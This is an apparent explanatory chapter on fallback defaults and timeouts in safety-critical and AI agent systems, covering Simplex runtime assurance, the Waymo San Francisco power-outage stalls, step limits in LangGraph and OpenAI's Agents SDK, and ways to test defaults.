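*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A state can look safe without being recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

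The system also needs a margin, because the machine keeps moving until the next check. In the earlier braking example, a car heading towards a wall at 30 metres a second needs 75 metres to stop. If the system checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller could accelerate by up to 3 metres a second every second, the car might travel another 3 metres before the next check and then need 76.5 metres to stop. The simple controller, which is the default, therefore has to take over when the wall is about 79.5 metres away. Checking only once a second would give the complex controller longer to think, but the default would have to take over earlier, at about 122 metres.

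For aircraft and robots, the recoverable states are much harder to work out. If engineers count too few states as recoverable, the simple controller takes over unnecessarily, and if they count too many, it takes over too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the success of Simplex as depending on the switching rule.

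The system also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control once the machine is safe and stable. That rule is not enough after a timeout, because a stopped car can be safe and stable while the program that drives it may still be stuck.

The unverified controller can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the impending crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup controller in such systems, so they can change the main controller without repeating that work. This helps if the main controller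 is a neural network.

Sha sets three conditions for this to work. Faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt the simple one, the simple program must run on time, and it must work correctly despite any fault the engineers have planned for. The first two can fail if both programs run on the same computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the simple program or the module that decides when to switch to it. Sha's group proposed putting the simple program on its own chip, where such a fault could not reach it.

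### Minimal risk conditions and fail-safe trajectories

Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which a default should end. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car with no driver has to reach it without human help. It might park on the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, stop in its lane. The risk is minimal compared with the alternatives, but may still be considerable if the lane is on a motorway.

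Reaching a safe stop takes time and planning, and the planner may be the part that has failed. A car can avoid relying on it by always keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready, meaning a path to a safe stop that it has already checked. Suppose the car plans one second of driving at a time:

1. The car begins a plan that consists of one second of normal driving followed by a safe stop.
2. During that second, the planner works on the next plan, which also ends in a safe stop.
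3. A separate checker tests whether the whole of the new plan, including the stop, avoids every place that other road users could reach.
4. If the new plan passes before the second is over, the car switches to it and never carries out the old stop. If the plan is late or fails the test, the car carries out the stop it already has.

As long as the car started with a checked way to stop, it always has one, so it can handle a planner that never halts the same way as one that finishes a moment too late.

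*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* applies runtime checks to Simplex itself, so engineers no longer have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that the architecture is safe and tested it on groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

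Such guarantees depend on correct assumptions about how fast and in which directions others can move. They also cover only the failures the checker tests for. A car that stops without hitting anything passes a test for collisions, even if it is blocking a fire engine.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis, as described earlier, sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation at a dark traffic light. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that the cars wait until somebody answers. It gave this account of the day:

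- At about noon, the first traffic lights went dark. For several hours, the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 PM, Waymo began returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and replies took longer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited.
- At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

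Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, but later released the figures. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some of these had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

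SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, instead reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is more cars than Waymo had in the area, so the agency probably counted stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 retrievals fits Waymo's account, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

The delays caused by the default were harder to reverse than the 96% figure suggests. SFCTA says that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

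Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's managers could have suspended the service sooner. But the design also contributed, because every car relied on the same group of remote workers, and Waymo's account mentions no time limit after which a car would stop waiting. The cars could also have pulled over and parked, but Waymo did not tell them to do this until it suspended the service, almost an hour after the requests surged.

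Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. Software now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company also told city officials that it had set up a system for prioritising problems and given more training to the people who answer its emergency hotline.

These changes should make a backlog less likely in another power cut, but they don't settle what a car should do if nobody answers. That could still happen after an earthquake, for example, when cars might ask about damaged roads instead of dark traffic lights. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. Outsiders can't easily estimate how long a backlog would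 last, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

### Step limits in agent software

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. Token caps limit the length of each response, but the loop could still continue forever, so most agent software also limits the number of steps.

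LangGraph, made by LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps and raises an error when the agent reaches the maximum number of steps. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* says the cause is often an infinite loop, such as step A leading to step B and B leading back to A. A complex agent can also reach the limit while working normally. The error is the same in both cases, so LangChain advises developers to look for a loop if they did not expect many steps, and otherwise to raise the limit.

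OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, limits the number of turns an agent can take. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that exceeding the limit raises an error called MaxTurnsExceeded, which developers can replace with their own message. OpenAI's example message tells the user that the agent couldn't finish within the limit and asks for a narrower request. A single turn could last forever if a tool never responded, so the toolkit also has time limits for tools.

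Neither kind of limit undoes what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent has to send 50 invoices and reaches its limit after sending 30. A message like the one in OpenAI's example doesn't mention the 30 already sent. If the user runs the agent again from the start, the first 30 customers may get a second invoice.

The developer therefore needs a record of the finished work. In OpenAI's toolkit, the error can include a list of what the agent produced before it stopped, but developers may not know how to get it. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reported that they couldn't retrieve the last result, even though the agent seemed to have done some of the work. Trying one more turn produced the same error. OpenAI's documentation also lists add-on software that saves an agent's progress so that a long task can continue after a failure.

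A run that pauses for human approval is easier to continue, because the toolkit can resume it from a saved state. For a task with irreversible steps, a developer could similarly save the agent's state at the turn limit and ask the user whether to continue.

### How much testing is enough?

A default that passes 100 out of 100 independent trials could still fail about 3% of the time, because a default with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. To be equally confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, builders need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

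Testing alone cannot establish the reliability that some industries require. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it occurs at most about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through testing would take some 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers therefore keep the backup controller simple enough to verify mathematically, and use tests to look for mistakes in the assumptions behind the proof.

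These calculations also assume that the trials resemble the cases in which the default will run. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company could not tell from those what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

### Fault injection

Builders can deliberately cause a fault, such as a disconnected sensor, a corrupted message or a crashed planner, and watch what the system does. For a fleet, they also need to cause the same fault in many machines at once. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would probably have passed, because a remote worker would have answered promptly.

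The F-16 experiments come close to fault injection because the neural networks made real mistakes that the architecture had to handle. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) used Simplex in a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. Afterwards, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and cars stopped when their positions were too uncertain. The 99% figure measures the accuracy of the reports, not how often stopping prevented a collision.

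### Forcing a timeout at each stage

A default that is safe at the start of a task may be harmful halfway through. Builders can find such problems by interrupting the agent after every stage and examining what it leaves behind. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new server:

| Last stage finished before the timeout | If the agent just stops | Better default |
|---|---|---|
| None | The shop runs normally | Stop |
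| Closed the shop to new orders | The shop stays closed | Reopen it on the old server |
| Copied the data to the new server | The shop stays closed | Reopen it on the old server |
| Switched the shop to the new server | The shop stays closed | Reopen it on the new server |
| Reopened the shop | The shop runs normally | Stop |

Builders who interrupt the agent only at the beginning and end of a task could wrongly conclude that stopping is always safe. They should also interrupt it during each stage, for instance when it has copied half the data, and while it is carrying out the default. Nobody seems to have published results from a test that forces a timeout at every stage of an AI agent's task.

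### Varying the budget

Builders can run the same case with different budgets to find decisions that depend on when the agent stops. If an agent says yes after 10 seconds, no after 20 and yes again after 40, its answer at the deadline deserves little trust.

A test of defaults should include some consecutive depth limits as well as a wide range. Two depth-limited FairBots with different defaults swap actions each time the limit increases by one. A test at depths 2, 4, 8 and 16 would miss this because all four numbers are even.

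Researchers ran this kind of test when they cut language models' reasoning short, as described earlier. For those models and questions, a budget that removed only the last quarter of the reasoning would have done little harm.

### Exact and altered copies

If an agent may meet copies of itself, its builders should test it against both exact and altered copies. A test with exact copies would show, for example, that two BudgetBots with equal time limits both defect. To check whether cooperation depends on details that shouldn't matter, the builders can add a blank line to the copy, rename its variables, change its time limit or use last month's version of the program. CliqueBot would fail with any altered copy because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

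The programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner passed a harder test by mostly cooperating even though their code differed. The experiment did not test what the programs would do if they ran out of time.

### Opponents that stall

A trial match against any slow program before the 2013 tournament would have exposed the weakness that made HonoreDB's entry time out against Quinn's. Builders can separate the effect of an opponent's delay from the effect of its defection by testing the agent against a fast cooperator, a slow cooperator, a fast defector, and a slow defector. If the agent cooperates with the fast cooperator but not with the slow one, the delay alone has changed its decision. If it defects against the fast defector but cooperates with the slow defector, an opponent can exploit it by stalling. The builders should then lengthen the delay gradually, since an agent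 with a 10-second limit may handle a delay of 4 seconds and fail at 6.
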